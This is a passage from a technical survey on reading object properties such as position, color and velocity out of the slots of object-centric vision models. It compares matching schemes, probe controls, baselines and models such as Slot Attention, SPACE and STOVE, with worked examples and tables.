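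The units of the coordinates also affect the result. Locatello and colleagues found that stretching the coordinate scale, which gives position more weight in the loss, improved average precision at strict distance thresholds but could make the other properties less accurate. The same weighting also affects which slot is paired with which object. Converting the positions above from meters to centimeters would increase their squared errors 10,000-fold, and color would then hardly influence the pairing.

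### Pairing by loss or by mask

The example paired objects with slots using the probe's own errors, a method called loss matching. Mask matching instead pairs each object with the slot whose mask is most similar to the object's true mask. Dittadi and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which for binary masks is the number of shared pixels divided by the geometric mean of the two mask sizes.

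If the cube covers 100 pixels, with C's mask covering 60 of them and A's mask the other 40, the similarity is 0.77 for C and 0.63 for A, so mask matching assigns the cube to C. Color accuracy stays at 100 percent, but the vertical $R^2$ drops from 0.92 to 0.74. Loss matching picked A because its prediction was better, although A covers the smaller part of the cube.

Loss matching can flatter a model much more than this. Imagine slots that contain nothing about the image, only a trace of which slot they are, as might happen when each slot starts from its own learned vector. Six objects lie at random points on a line from 0 to 1. The probe always answers 1/7 for the first slot, 2/7 for the second, and so on up to 6/7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the leftmost guess with the leftmost object, the next guess with the next object, and so on. For n objects, the average squared error of such guesses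 is $1/(6(n+1))$, and the variance of a random point on the line is $1/12$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/(6(n+1))}{1/12} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

A probe that has learned nothing about the picture can therefore score 0.33 for two objects and 0.71 for six. The gain is smaller in practice because a single pairing has to suit several properties at once. Dittadi and colleagues noticed the effect in models without slots, where a varied set of uninformed guesses can be enough for the algorithm to find acceptable matches. To make the comparison fair, they trained the constant guesses for those models, using ten random starts.

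Mask matching removes this advantage because the pairing ignores the probe's answers, but it depends on good masks. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, repainted simple scenes in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and compared Slot Attention with MONet, an older model that uses a separate network to cut the image into regions. MONet grouped pixels by color, so one slot could hold fragments of several objects. MONet's probe scores were much higher under loss matching than under mask matching, especially for numerical properties, while Slot Attention's were about the same under both. Papa and colleagues attribute MONet's gap to its masks, which made the pairing unstable. Some of the gap may also come from the advantage that loss matching gives the probe, and the comparison can't separate the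 two causes.

Mask matching can also overstate a model's accuracy if the scorer drops bad pairs. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) pairs slots with objects by prediction error when the task is to list the class and position of every object. When the task is to recognize the object in a slot, it pairs them by mask overlap and discards pairs whose intersection over union is below 0.1. Such a cutoff is reasonable for measuring what can be read from a slot about the object it covers. But if a model finds the cup and the bowl and misses the plate, the plate drops out of the score, and accuracy can be 100 percent with a third of the objects missing. A score with a cutoff should come with the share of objects that passed it.

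Reporting both pairings takes little extra work, since the frozen model stays the same and only the small probe has to be retrained. A large gap between their scores suggests a problem with the masks or the pairing.

### What a score has to beat

An accuracy of 60 percent is poor for material, which has two values in CLEVR, and respectable for color, which has eight. Dittadi and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of the best constant guess, which is the most common value for a categorical property and the mean for a numerical one. If all values are equally common, the constant guess gets 12.5 percent for color and 50 percent for material.

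For numeric properties, $R^2$ already includes a baseline, since guessing the mean scores exactly 0 and a probe that does worse scores below 0. *Adaptive Slot Attention* reports a negative $R^2$ for position on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects when the model had only three slots. This baseline does not account for the gain from loss matching calculated above, because the matching algorithm gains nothing by choosing among identical guesses.

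### Probe size and control tasks

A linear probe can miss a property that a slot stores nonlinearly, as the $z^3$ example showed. A larger probe can find it, but may also learn things the slot does not make explicit. Dittadi and colleagues tried a linear probe and probes with one, two and three hidden layers of 256 units. For a 64-number slot and the 17 outputs CLEVR requires, the linear probe has 1,105 parameters and the one-layer probe about 21,000. Larger probes often made little difference, though a hidden layer clearly helped with some properties, including the color of CLEVR objects in Slot Attention.

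The standard check for whether a probe is too large comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that finds each word's part of speech reads it from the network's representation or learns the task itself. They built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Since the tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

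| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also learn arbitrary tags almost perfectly, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and smaller training sets also helped in some settings. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

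Researchers still use control tasks, with some changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines selectivity the same way but says a low value leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the measure can mislead. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random tags cannot be in the representation. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also contributes to the control score.

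Positions are numbers, so the control has to change. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, trains the probe on the shuffled set ten times, and reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{probing task error}}{\text{control task error}}$$

An average position error of 0.2 against a control error of 0.8 would give 0.75.

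A more recent design also controls for where a representation comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states of a language model lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. States from early reasoning steps succeed more often than states from late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the step. One control gives all states from the same step a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each step, which preserves the step's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this second control.

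In slot models, the slot's index corresponds to the reasoning step. Shuffling the property labels among slots with the same index would show whether a probe reads more than the index. A different control, for the gain from loss matching, is to give each image the list of objects from another image and train a probe on these wrong lists. If the probe still reaches an $R^2$ above 0, the pairing is producing the score. Dittadi and colleagues and Papa and colleagues compared their probes with constant or random guesses, which test for neither problem.

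A probe can pass such controls and still read the wrong property. If all the cups in the training images are white, a probe trained to detect cups may be detecting the color white instead. The synthetic scenes that Dittadi and colleagues used avoid this problem because the properties of their objects are independent of one another. Object properties are less independent in kitchens, so there the probe needs testing on a few cups of other colors.

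### Language models as probes

A probe needs retraining for every new property, which Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, consider too cumbersome for broad evaluation. They instead feed the slots through a small connector network into a language model, train the two on image-and-text data, and then ask questions. The language model is a very large probe with a lot of prior knowledge, so a baseline is especially important. When Singh and colleagues replaced the slots with random noise, a three-billion-parameter model still correctly answered 38.2 percent of the questions in GQA, a set of questions about photographs. With slots from DINOSAUR, a version of Slot Attention that reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels, it correctly answered 49.7 percent, so only the difference of 11.5 points can be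 credited to the slots.

A correct answer from such a model could also come from the wrong slot. Singh and colleagues therefore compute how strongly the answer reacts to small changes in each slot and select the most influential slots, as many as there are objects in the question. They then multiply the score for each correct answer by the overlap between the masks of these slots and the true masks. If the answer "red" for the cube depended mostly on slot A, which covers 40 of the cube's 100 pixels, the score would be 0.4, whereas loss matching and plain accuracy would both give 1.

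### Reading a slot without labels

A probe needs a set of images with known properties, which may not exist for the place where a robot works. Some properties can come straight from the slot's own mask and picture. Write $m_k(p)$ for slot k's share of the pixel at location p. The center of the mask is

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_p m_k(p)\, p}{\sum_p m_k(p)}$$

and this gives the object's position in the image without any training.

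The formula can fail badly when applied directly to Slot Attention, whose slots usually share the background. Suppose an image is 128 pixels wide and high and contains a single 100-pixel object centered 32 pixels from the left edge, and the model has seven slots. The object's slot has all of the object's pixels and a one-seventh share of each of the other 16,284 pixels, which adds a background mass of about 2,326 pixels centered near the middle of the image. The formula then places the object's center 62.9 pixels from the left edge instead of 32. Keeping only the pixels where the slot's share exceeds one half removes the background and gives the correct center.

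Partial occlusion causes an error in the mask's center that no threshold will fix. If a plate hides the right half of a cup 20 pixels wide, the center of the visible part lies 5 pixels to the left of the cup's center. The mask also gives a position in the image, while CLEVR's labels give positions in the three-dimensional scene. A probe can learn the conversion from labeled examples, but converting a mask center requires the camera's position and angle.

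One can read an object's color by averaging the slot's decoded picture over its mask and taking the nearest color on a list, but lighting makes this less reliable. In RGB, CLEVR's red is (173, 35, 35) and its brown is (129, 74, 25). A red cube whose visible faces appear at 70 percent brightness averages about (121, 25, 25), which is 54 units from red and 50 from brown, so the method labels it brown. A trained probe would presumably learn to allow for shading.

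Readouts of this kind add no weights that could memorize anything, so they need no control task. Someone looking at a live scene also doesn't need matching, because the mask shows which object the slot represents. These readouts can also help check a probe. If the probe places the cup on the left of the table and the mask is on the right, at least one of them is wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing where the cup is.

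However, they show only what the decoder draws, so they miss anything else a slot contains, such as the information about other objects that Brady and colleagues found in their slots. They also cannot show properties that leave no visible trace in a single frame, such as weight.

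## Position, shape and color read from still images

A probe's score depends on the property, the dataset and the model that produced the slots, so one experiment on one dataset is weak evidence about slots in general. Dittadi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on still images. On each of five synthetic datasets, they trained four object-centric models ten times each and two autoencoders without slots five times each. Training all 250 models took about 1.44 years of computing on one graphics card.

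The four models divide an image differently. Slot Attention lets all slots compete at once. MONet cuts out one region after another and compresses each region separately. GENESIS works similarly but also learns how the regions depend on one another. SPACE lays a grid over the image and fits a bounding box to each foreground object, with a few extra slots for the background.

| Dataset | Objects per image | Numerical properties | Categories (number of values) |
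|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 | 3 to 6 | position | color (8), shape (3), material (2), size (2) |
| Multi-dSprites | 2 to 5 | position, scale, color as red, green and blue values | shape (3) |
| Tetrominoes | 3 | position | color (6), shape (19) |
| Shapestacks | 2 to 6 | none | color (6), shape (3) |
| Objects Room | 1 to 3 | no labels | no labels |

Objects Room has masks but no property labels, so the probes cover four datasets, and only three of those have position labels. Position means a place in the picture in Tetrominoes and Multi-dSprites, but in CLEVR it means a place on the floor of a three-dimensional scene, so the readout has to undo the camera's perspective.

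### What the probes recovered

Dittadi and colleagues published the scores for each property as bar charts. They found that a probe with one hidden layer predicted properties accurately for most combinations of model and dataset. A linear probe gave similar results overall, with some exceptions.

| Property | One hidden layer clearly beat a linear probe | Still larger probes helped further |
|---|---|---|
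| Position | SPACE on Multi-dSprites | no case named |
| Size | no case named | no case named |
| Color | Slot Attention on CLEVR; MONet, GENESIS and SPACE on Tetrominoes | no case named |
| Shape | MONet and Slot Attention on CLEVR | SPACE on Multi-dSprites; MONet, GENESIS and SPACE on Tetrominoes |

Shape appears most often among these exceptions, which is plausible because no simple quantity in an image grows steadily from "cube" to "sphere". On Tetrominoes, however, a linear probe of Slot Attention identified all 19 shapes perfectly. Always guessing the same shape would be right about 5 percent of the time if the shapes are equally common.

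The color exceptions are more surprising. Suppose a slot stored an object's color as a plain vector $x$ of red, green and blue values. The natural way to name the color is to pick the listed color $c$ closest to $x$, and

$$-\lVert x - c \rVert^2 = -\lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\, c \cdot x - \lVert c \rVert^2$$

The $\lVert x \rVert^2$ term in the squared distance is the same for every color $c$, so the closest color has the highest value of $2\, c \cdot x - \lVert c \rVert^2$, which is linear in $x$. A linear probe could therefore classify all six Tetrominoes colors without error. Since MONet, GENESIS and SPACE needed a hidden layer on this dataset, their slots must store color less directly.

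### Autoencoders without slots

For comparison, Dittadi and colleagues probed variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress the whole image into one vector and rebuild the image from it. The vector had 64 numbers for each slot in an object-centric model, or 448 for CLEVR, where those models had seven slots.

No part of a VAE's vector belongs to a single object, so the probe must read the whole vector and output the properties of all the objects at once. Even a linear probe then has 448 inputs and 7 × 17 = 119 outputs, or about 53,000 parameters, while a linear probe on a 64-number slot needs only 1,105. The VAE probe also benefits more than the slot probe from loss matching, which can reward varied guesses.

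Despite these advantages, the VAEs tended to score lower, though not always by much. Scores for color and size in CLEVR and for color in Tetrominoes were well above the constant-guess baseline. The VAEs often scored well on position in all three datasets, scale in Multi-dSprites and color in Shapestacks, but the baselines for those properties were high too.

Larger probes often failed to close the gap between the VAEs and the slot-based models, but in a few cases they helped a great deal. For shape in Tetrominoes and color in Shapestacks, accuracy rose from baseline level with a linear probe to fairly high with one or two hidden layers. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the VAEs contain the information in a form that is harder to use. This is a modest advantage for slots, and it applies to small models trained on simple scenes. The researchers call for fairer comparisons, particularly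 with larger datasets and models.

### Segmentation scores as a guide to readouts

Property labels are often unavailable, so it would help to know which easier measurement predicts a good readout. Dittadi and colleagues compared several scores across their models using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two scores rank the models in the same order. FG-ARI correlated strongly with probe performance for every property on every dataset. Reconstruction error also tracked probe performance on every dataset, but generally less closely.

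Segmentation covering gave inconsistent results. It finds the highest intersection over union between each true object's mask and any predicted mask, then averages these scores across objects. Unlike FG-ARI, it penalizes slots for also covering background, which Slot Attention's slots usually do. The probe results suggest that the extra background does little harm to the slot's information about the cup.

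The correlations cover four architectures with ten training runs each, so they may arise partly because some architectures are better than others at both tasks. They are good evidence for choosing among models, but weaker evidence that a small gain in FG-ARI within one architecture will improve the readouts.

### One unfamiliar object in a familiar scene

Robots will meet objects that were absent from their training data. To test how object-centric models handle such objects, Dittadi and colleagues trained them on the original images only, then altered one object per image. They randomly shifted the object's color on CLEVR, Tetrominoes and Shapestacks, and added a triangle to Multi-dSprites, which otherwise has no triangles. In a further test, they repainted one object in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*.

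Probes trained on the original images read the unchanged objects about as well as before, but often did significantly worse on the altered object. Dittadi and colleagues did not test the color or material of a recolored or repainted object, or the shape of the triangle, so the errors were in properties that the alteration had not touched, such as position and size. If a cup has an unfamiliar pattern, a reviewer should be wary of the readout of its location too, but can still rely on the readout of the plate beside it.

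This is hard to detect from the masks. New colors and shapes usually left FG-ARI unchanged, though not for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes, and repainting an object lowered it moderately in some cases. But reconstruction error often rose sharply, as the models could still separate the unfamiliar object but could not reconstruct it accurately. A reviewer could compare a slot's reconstruction with the camera image inside the slot's mask and treat a large mismatch as a reason to distrust the slot's readouts. This check would be less reliable for MONet, which reconstructs unfamiliar objects fairly well even when it segments them wrongly, probably because it groups pixels by color.

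Dittadi and colleagues then retrained the probes on the altered images and found no clear improvement. They concluded that the alteration had damaged the slots themselves and that a new probe cannot easily repair the damage. However, according to their appendix, they left the altered objects out of both the matching and the training, which weakens this conclusion. The new probes were trained only on unchanged objects, whose slots had been readable all along. The new probes' failure on repainted objects shows that this kind of retraining does not help. A probe trained on labeled examples of repainted objects might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

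### Changes to the whole scene

The tests that altered whole scenes have no such gap, because the retrained probes learned from all the objects. Dittadi and colleagues covered part of each scene with a gray square two fifths as wide and as high as the image. In another test, they cropped each image to its middle and enlarged it by half. In a third, they took models trained on CLEVR scenes of up to six objects and tested them on scenes with more than six.

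The gray square and the extra objects generally had little effect on FG-ARI, while cropping often caused a large drop. Probe scores fell in most cases, by about as much as they had for single altered objects. Retraining the probes improved the scores slightly but did not restore them to their original level.

Here the loss is more likely to be in the slots, though some of it is unavoidable. If the gray square covers half of a cup, or the crop cuts that half off, no encoder can recover it from the image. The loss under enlargement is more clearly a failure of the models, because the objects still in view are fully visible and differ from the training objects only in size.

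### Slot Attention trained on the labels

Locatello and colleagues had measured property readouts before this study, but they trained the image encoder, the slots and a small output network together on labeled CLEVR images with three to ten objects. Their scores therefore do not apply to slots trained without labels.

Their measure was average precision at several distance limits, on coordinates that run from -3 to 3.

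| Method | No limit | Limit 1 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 94.3 | 86.7 | 56.0 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Deep Set Prediction Network, 30 steps | 85.2 | 81.1 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| Deep Set Prediction Network, 10 steps | 72.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| Fixed, ordered slots | 19.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Deep Set Prediction Network, an earlier method, refines its list of predictions by gradient descent for each image. The model in the last row replaces Slot Attention with an ordinary network whose slots have a fixed order.

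Slot Attention usually predicted the categories correctly but placed the objects imprecisely. A small CLEVR object has a radius of about 0.35, so a limit of 0.5 on position error is larger than the object's radius. At a limit of 0.125, about a third of the radius, almost no predictions passed.

A ten-object scene that Locatello and colleagues picked for its difficulty shows the same pattern. After three rounds of attention, the model predicted all the categories correctly for nine objects but predicted cyan for a purple sphere. Position errors ranged from 0.22 to 0.68. After five rounds, the categories were correct for all ten objects, but position errors still ranged from 0.22 to 0.73.

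The training loss probably accounts for some of the imprecision. The network learned coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the loss for an error $e$ is $e^2/2$ in that range. A position error of 0.5 on one original axis becomes 0.083 and adds about 0.0035 to the loss. A confident wrong color adds 1, or 288 times as much, because the output is off by 1 both for the color it chose and for the right one. Small position errors therefore have little influence on training. This fits the finding that giving coordinates more weight improved average precision at strict limits.

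Locatello and colleagues also removed the position code from the image features. The network predicted the categories as well as before, but its position estimates were clearly worse. The slots therefore get much of their information about location from that code.

These scores can't be compared directly with the $R^2$ values that Dittadi and colleagues used. A rough conversion shows how different the two measures are. Assume that objects are spread evenly over the floor, which gives each coordinate a variance of 3, and that readout errors follow a bell curve of equal width in both directions. The share of objects placed within a distance $d$ is then

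$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{6\,(1 - R^2)}\right)$$

| $R^2$ for each coordinate | Within 0.5 | Within 0.25 | Within 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 57% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 65% | 23% |

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.95, more than two fifths of the predicted positions would be off by more than the radius of a small object. The error in units of length is more useful than $R^2$ for questions such as whether a cup will clear the edge of a plate.

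### Textured scenes

CLEVR objects have plain colors and stand on a plain gray floor. Papa and colleagues gave objects complex textures, which make color a poor guide to where an object ends. MONet tends to group pixels by color, and this hurt its readouts on the textured objects. According to Dittadi and colleagues, those experiments also showed that FG-ARI still tracked probe performance on complex textures, while reconstruction error did not. A model that groups pixels by color can reconstruct a textured scene well without giving any object its own slot. FG-ARI, which needs labeled masks, is therefore the better measure for choosing a model for textured scenes when such masks are available.

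Results on *CLEVRTEX*, a dataset with patterned objects and backgrounds, indicate how much harder such scenes are. In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained Slot Attention ten times on each of several datasets and compared it with their own method, SLASH, which smooths the attention maps and predicts each object's position during training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs.

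| Model and dataset | mIoU | ARI with background | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, CLEVR6 | 49.5 ± 20.5 | 63.0 ± 42.1 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |
| SLASH, CLEVR6 | 63.6 ± 4.3 | 90.3 ± 4.3 | 94.2 ± 1.3 |
| Slot Attention, CLEVRTEX | 22.2 ± 4.3 | 38.1 ± 12.5 | 52.1 ± 5.9 |
| SLASH, CLEVRTEX | 34.7 ± 5.3 | 59.4 ± 11.5 | 61.9 ± 6.4 |

On CLEVR6, Slot Attention separated the objects in nearly every run, but in some runs the slots also took in much of the background. This did not affect FG-ARI, but the other two scores varied greatly between runs. Probes would presumably read such slots quite well, but a position taken from the center of the mask would be badly off. On CLEVRTEX, FG-ARI fell to 52.1. If the link between FG-ARI and probe scores holds there, readouts should be much worse than on CLEVR6, but Kim and colleagues did not measure property accuracy.

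SLASH has its own position readout, a small network that predicts each object's image coordinates from its slot. A second network converts the coordinates into a vector that the model adds back to the slot. The first network trains on the centers of bounding boxes, with labels for 75 percent of the objects in 10 percent of the images. Most of the improvement in mIoU came from SLASH's smoothing step, which needs no labels. On CLEVRTEX, smoothing alone raised mIoU from 22.2 to 31.4, while the position networks alone raised it to 25.1.

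### Models that store position separately

Another approach is to design the model so that some properties have a known place in the representation. SPACE, an early example, includes bounding-box variables in each foreground slot. Dittadi and colleagues gave their probes all of a slot's variables, including any that represent location, yet SPACE was the only model whose position readout on Multi-dSprites clearly needed a hidden layer. A variable that the decoder uses as a position need not be a plain coordinate, and reading it may require knowing how the decoder transforms it.

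SPACE also needed careful tuning, because a badly chosen box size can make it split one object or merge several. Dittadi and colleagues trained 100 trial models per dataset to find suitable settings.

Biza and colleagues introduced Invariant Slot Attention in 2023. It gives each slot its own position and scale in addition to its vector. If $g_i$ is the location of image feature i, slot j computes

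$$p_j = \frac{\sum_i \text{attn}_{i,j}\, g_i}{\sum_i \text{attn}_{i,j}}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \text{attn}_{i,j}\,(g_i - p_j)^2}{\sum_i \text{attn}_{i,j}}}$$

The position is the center of the slot's attention and the scale is its spread, computed separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. In the next round, the model describes the location of each feature relative to the slot, as $(g_i - p_j)/s_j$ up to a constant factor. If a cup is centered at 0.2 with a scale of 0.1, a point on its rim at 0.3 has the relative coordinate 1. That coordinate is still 1 if the cup moves to 0.6, which puts the rim point at 0.7, or if the cup doubles in size. The vector can therefore leave out most information about the cup's position and apparent size, and should be similar for the same cup anywhere in the picture.

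An observer can read position and scale directly as numbers without training a probe, and a probe for color or shape has less variation to handle. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) used the method to separate an object's identity from its pose in video, which helped with removing and replacing objects.

These numbers are only as accurate as the attention they come from. For example, if the slot for a 10-pixel object in a 128-pixel image also has a seventh of the background, the formula gives a horizontal spread of about 37 pixels when the true spread is about 3. Partial occlusion shifts the position toward the visible part. The scale measures size in the image, so a small cup near the camera and a large one farther away can have the same scale. The vector alone is also less informative, because locating the object now requires $p_j$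 as well.

### Models with one block per factor

SysBinder, which Singh, Kim and Ahn introduced in 2022, tries to separate color and shape as well as position. It divides each slot into several blocks and updates each one with its own small network. Each block then attends to its own list of learned prototype vectors $c_1, \dots, c_P$ and takes a weighted average of them:

$$b' = \sum_{k=1}^{P} w_k\, c_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{P} w_k = 1$$

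This limits what a block can store, which encourages the model to give each block one factor, such as color. The design naturally suits categorical properties, since each value can have its own prototype, but it is less obviously suited to continuous properties, whose values have to lie between prototypes.

The blocks have no names, but one can find out what a block encodes by swapping it between two slots and decoding the result. If a red cube and a blue sphere swap colors and nothing else changes, the block holds color. With labels, one can also train a separate probe on each block to see which properties it predicts. The identifiability theorems don't guarantee that each block holds one property, because they allow a slot to mix an object's properties in any smooth, invertible way. A property may be spread over two blocks, or one block may hold two properties, and the designer chooses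 the number of blocks in advance.

SysBinder also doesn't produce the separate object images that make Slot Attention easy to inspect. Its Transformer decoder generates the image from all the slots together, so an observer has only the attention masks and the full decoded image to look at.

### Particles

Deep Latent Particles, which Daniel and Tamar introduced in 2022, replaces slots with many small units called particles. Each particle has coordinates in the image and a vector describing the appearance of the patch around them. A later version adds a scale, a depth and a transparency value. The decoder draws each patch at its coordinates, uses depth to determine which patches cover others, and leaves out particles whose transparency value marks them as unused.

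This format makes more properties explicit than Invariant Slot Attention does. An observer can see from the depth values that the cup is in front of the plate, and can discard unused particles without recognizing them from their pictures. Color and shape remain in the appearance vector, so reading them still requires a probe.

Each particle covers only a limited area. If patches are at most 20 pixels wide, a tray 60 pixels wide needs at least three side by side. Each particle's coordinates may be correct for its own patch but may not give the tray's center or size, and the observer has to work out which particles belong together. The format therefore suits small, compact objects best and works less well for furniture or anything that fills much of the view.

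## Velocity and predicted futures read from video slots

A single picture shows an object's position, shape and color, but not its velocity. A photograph of a cup halfway along a shelf looks the same whether the cup is sliding left, sliding right or standing still, so no encoder can recover the cup's velocity from it. A velocity probe on still-image slots could at best rely on regularities in the dataset. In OBJ3D, for example, a probe could learn that spheres near the front move and everything else rests, but it would then fail on a scene with a sliding cube.

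Reading an object's velocity requires information from at least two frames. Researchers can probe a single slot if it carries information from earlier frames. SAVi's slots may do so, because each one starts from its own value in the previous frame. Researchers can also read the object's position from its slots in two successive frames and subtract the first position from the second.

SAVi's usual training does little to make its slots store velocity. Reconstructing a frame requires each object's position in that frame, not its velocity. A stored velocity would help the prediction step prepare the slot for the next frame, but the correction step fixes a poor starting point anyway. When SAVi is trained on optical flow instead, its slots have to encode how far each object has moved. Averaging a slot's decoded flow over its mask should then give the object's velocity in the image without a probe,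 though no published study appears to have scored that readout against true velocities.

SlotFormer does not need velocity in any single slot either, because its Transformer receives the slots of several frames and can compare them. Wu and colleagues varied the number of observed frames on OBJ3D and measured an LPIPS error in the generated video of 0.093 with three frames, 0.088 with four, 0.080 with six and 0.082 with eight. This is consistent with the model estimating motion from differences between frames, although extra frames also help in other ways, such as showing an object before another one hides it. On the PHYRE puzzles a single frame is enough, because the initial arrangement determines what follows.

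### The noise in a differenced position

Suppose a probe reads an object's position along one axis, and its error $e_t$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently in each frame. Subtracting two successive readings gives

$$\hat v_t = \hat p_t - \hat p_{t-1} = v_t + (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the velocity error is

$$\sigma_v = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

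A position error of 0.05 gives a typical velocity error of 0.071 per frame, which is 71 percent of the true velocity for an object moving at 0.1 per frame. If the errors are normally distributed, the readout has the wrong direction in about 8 percent of frames. With the same error on both image axes, a cup at rest appears to move at 0.089 per frame on average, almost as fast as the moving object.

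A high position score is not evidence that an observer can read motion. If objects are spread evenly along an axis from -1 to 1, a position error of 0.05 gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. If their velocities are spread evenly between -0.1 and 0.1, estimating velocity by subtracting successive position readouts gives an $R^2$ of -0.5, which is worse than always predicting zero.

More frames reduce the noise. Fitting a straight line through n successive positions gives

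$$\sigma_v = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

which equals $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ for two frames and falls to 0.012 for six, or 12 percent of the true speed. But the line assumes a constant velocity. If a ball bounces off a wall halfway through the six frames, the fit gives a velocity near zero, just when a reviewer most wants to know which way the ball is going.

Errors in neighboring frames are often similar, so they partly cancel in the subtraction. If their correlation is $\rho$, the velocity error is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 0.022 for a correlation of 0.9. A constant offset cancels, but one that changes between frames does not. For example, when a cup slides behind a plate, the trailing edge of its visible part moves with the cup while the other edge stays at the plate's rim, so the center of the mask moves at half the cup's speed. Both slots must also hold the same object, because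 a swap between the two frames produces a false velocity.

### What slot vectors contain about velocity

No published study appears to have trained a velocity probe on the slots of the original SAVi or of SlotFormer. The closest test is in *FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026), which studied four shapes moving in a box with springs between some of them. Sood and Lee got their slots by applying Slot Attention to features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. They tried to recover each object's velocity at the start of a rollout from several sources, and measured the error as a percentage of the true speed, so always predicting zero gives an error of 100 percent.

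| Source of the velocity estimate | Error, as a share of true speed |
|---|---|
| Difference between smoothed positions one frame apart | 64.8% |
| Optical flow averaged under the slot's attention map | 66.7% |
| Positions over all 16 observed frames | 81.1% |
| Slot vectors | 99.0% |
| Always zero | 100% |

The slot vectors were almost useless for reading velocity, even though the training objective rewarded predicting the next frame's features, with extra weight on moving regions. The predictor had access to each slot's history, so no single slot had to store the motion. The appendix that reports the result does not describe the probe, and a stronger one might recover more velocity information. Slots trained on optical flow might also do better.

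Differencing also did poorly, and the formula above shows why. Sood and Lee used the center of each slot's attention map as the object's position. These estimates were off by 3.80 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, subtraction would give a velocity error of about 5.4 pixels per frame, roughly equal to the simulator's speed limit. Smoothing the positions first reduced the error to roughly two thirds of the true speed.

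Inaccurate velocities make the predictions that start from them worse. Sood and Lee deleted a spring in their model and scored how well the resulting change agreed with the simulator's, where 1 is full agreement. When the model was given the true spring connections between objects, the score was 0.25. Adding the true starting velocities raised it to 0.38, and adding the true positions as well did not raise it further. In separate runs, they trained on true positions with artificial noise. Once the noise passed about 1.7 pixels, the learned dynamics predicted worse than a model that assumes the objects move freely.

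Velocity is easier to find in some other networks. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) cites studies in which probes recovered speed, acceleration and direction from the hidden states of video and world models, although one study found that direction was spread over many units. The weak result for slots is probably due more to their training objective than to a general difficulty in storing motion.

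### STOVE and other models that set velocity apart

A designer can also reserve part of an object's state for velocity. *Structured Object-Aware Physics Prediction for Video Modeling and Planning* (Kossen, Stelzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced STOVE, a video model that predates Slot Attention. Each object's state vector begins with six numbers that give its position, size and velocity in the horizontal and vertical directions. The dynamics network can use the remaining, unnamed entries freely. An observer can read the velocity directly from two of the six numbers, without a probe or labels.

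STOVE also starts from differenced positions, but it does not rely on them alone. It first pairs the objects in the new frame with those in the previous one by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the smallest displacement. The change in position then gives one velocity estimate $v_1$, and the dynamics network computes another, $v_2$, from the previous state. STOVE treats both as bell curves, with widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and multiplies them, which gives a weighted average:

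$$\hat v = \frac{v_1/\sigma_1^2 + v_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

If the velocity estimated from the images is 0.17 with an uncertainty of 0.07 and the dynamics network predicts 0.10 with an uncertainty of 0.02, the combined estimate is 0.105 with an uncertainty of 0.019. Giving the network's prediction this much weight suppresses most of the noise, but it would also make the estimate slow to react if someone pushed the object by hand, because the network would still predict the old velocity with low uncertainty.

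Kossen and colleagues tested STOVE on simulated billiard balls and on balls that attract one another. After eight observed frames, they measured the average distance between predicted and true positions in a box one unit wide and summed it over the next ten frames.

| Model | Billiards | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics network, trained on true positions and velocities | 0.232 | 0.013 |
| STOVE | 0.418 | 0.142 |
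| STOVE without named velocity | 0.460 | 0.174 |
| DDPAE | 0.482 | 0.298 |
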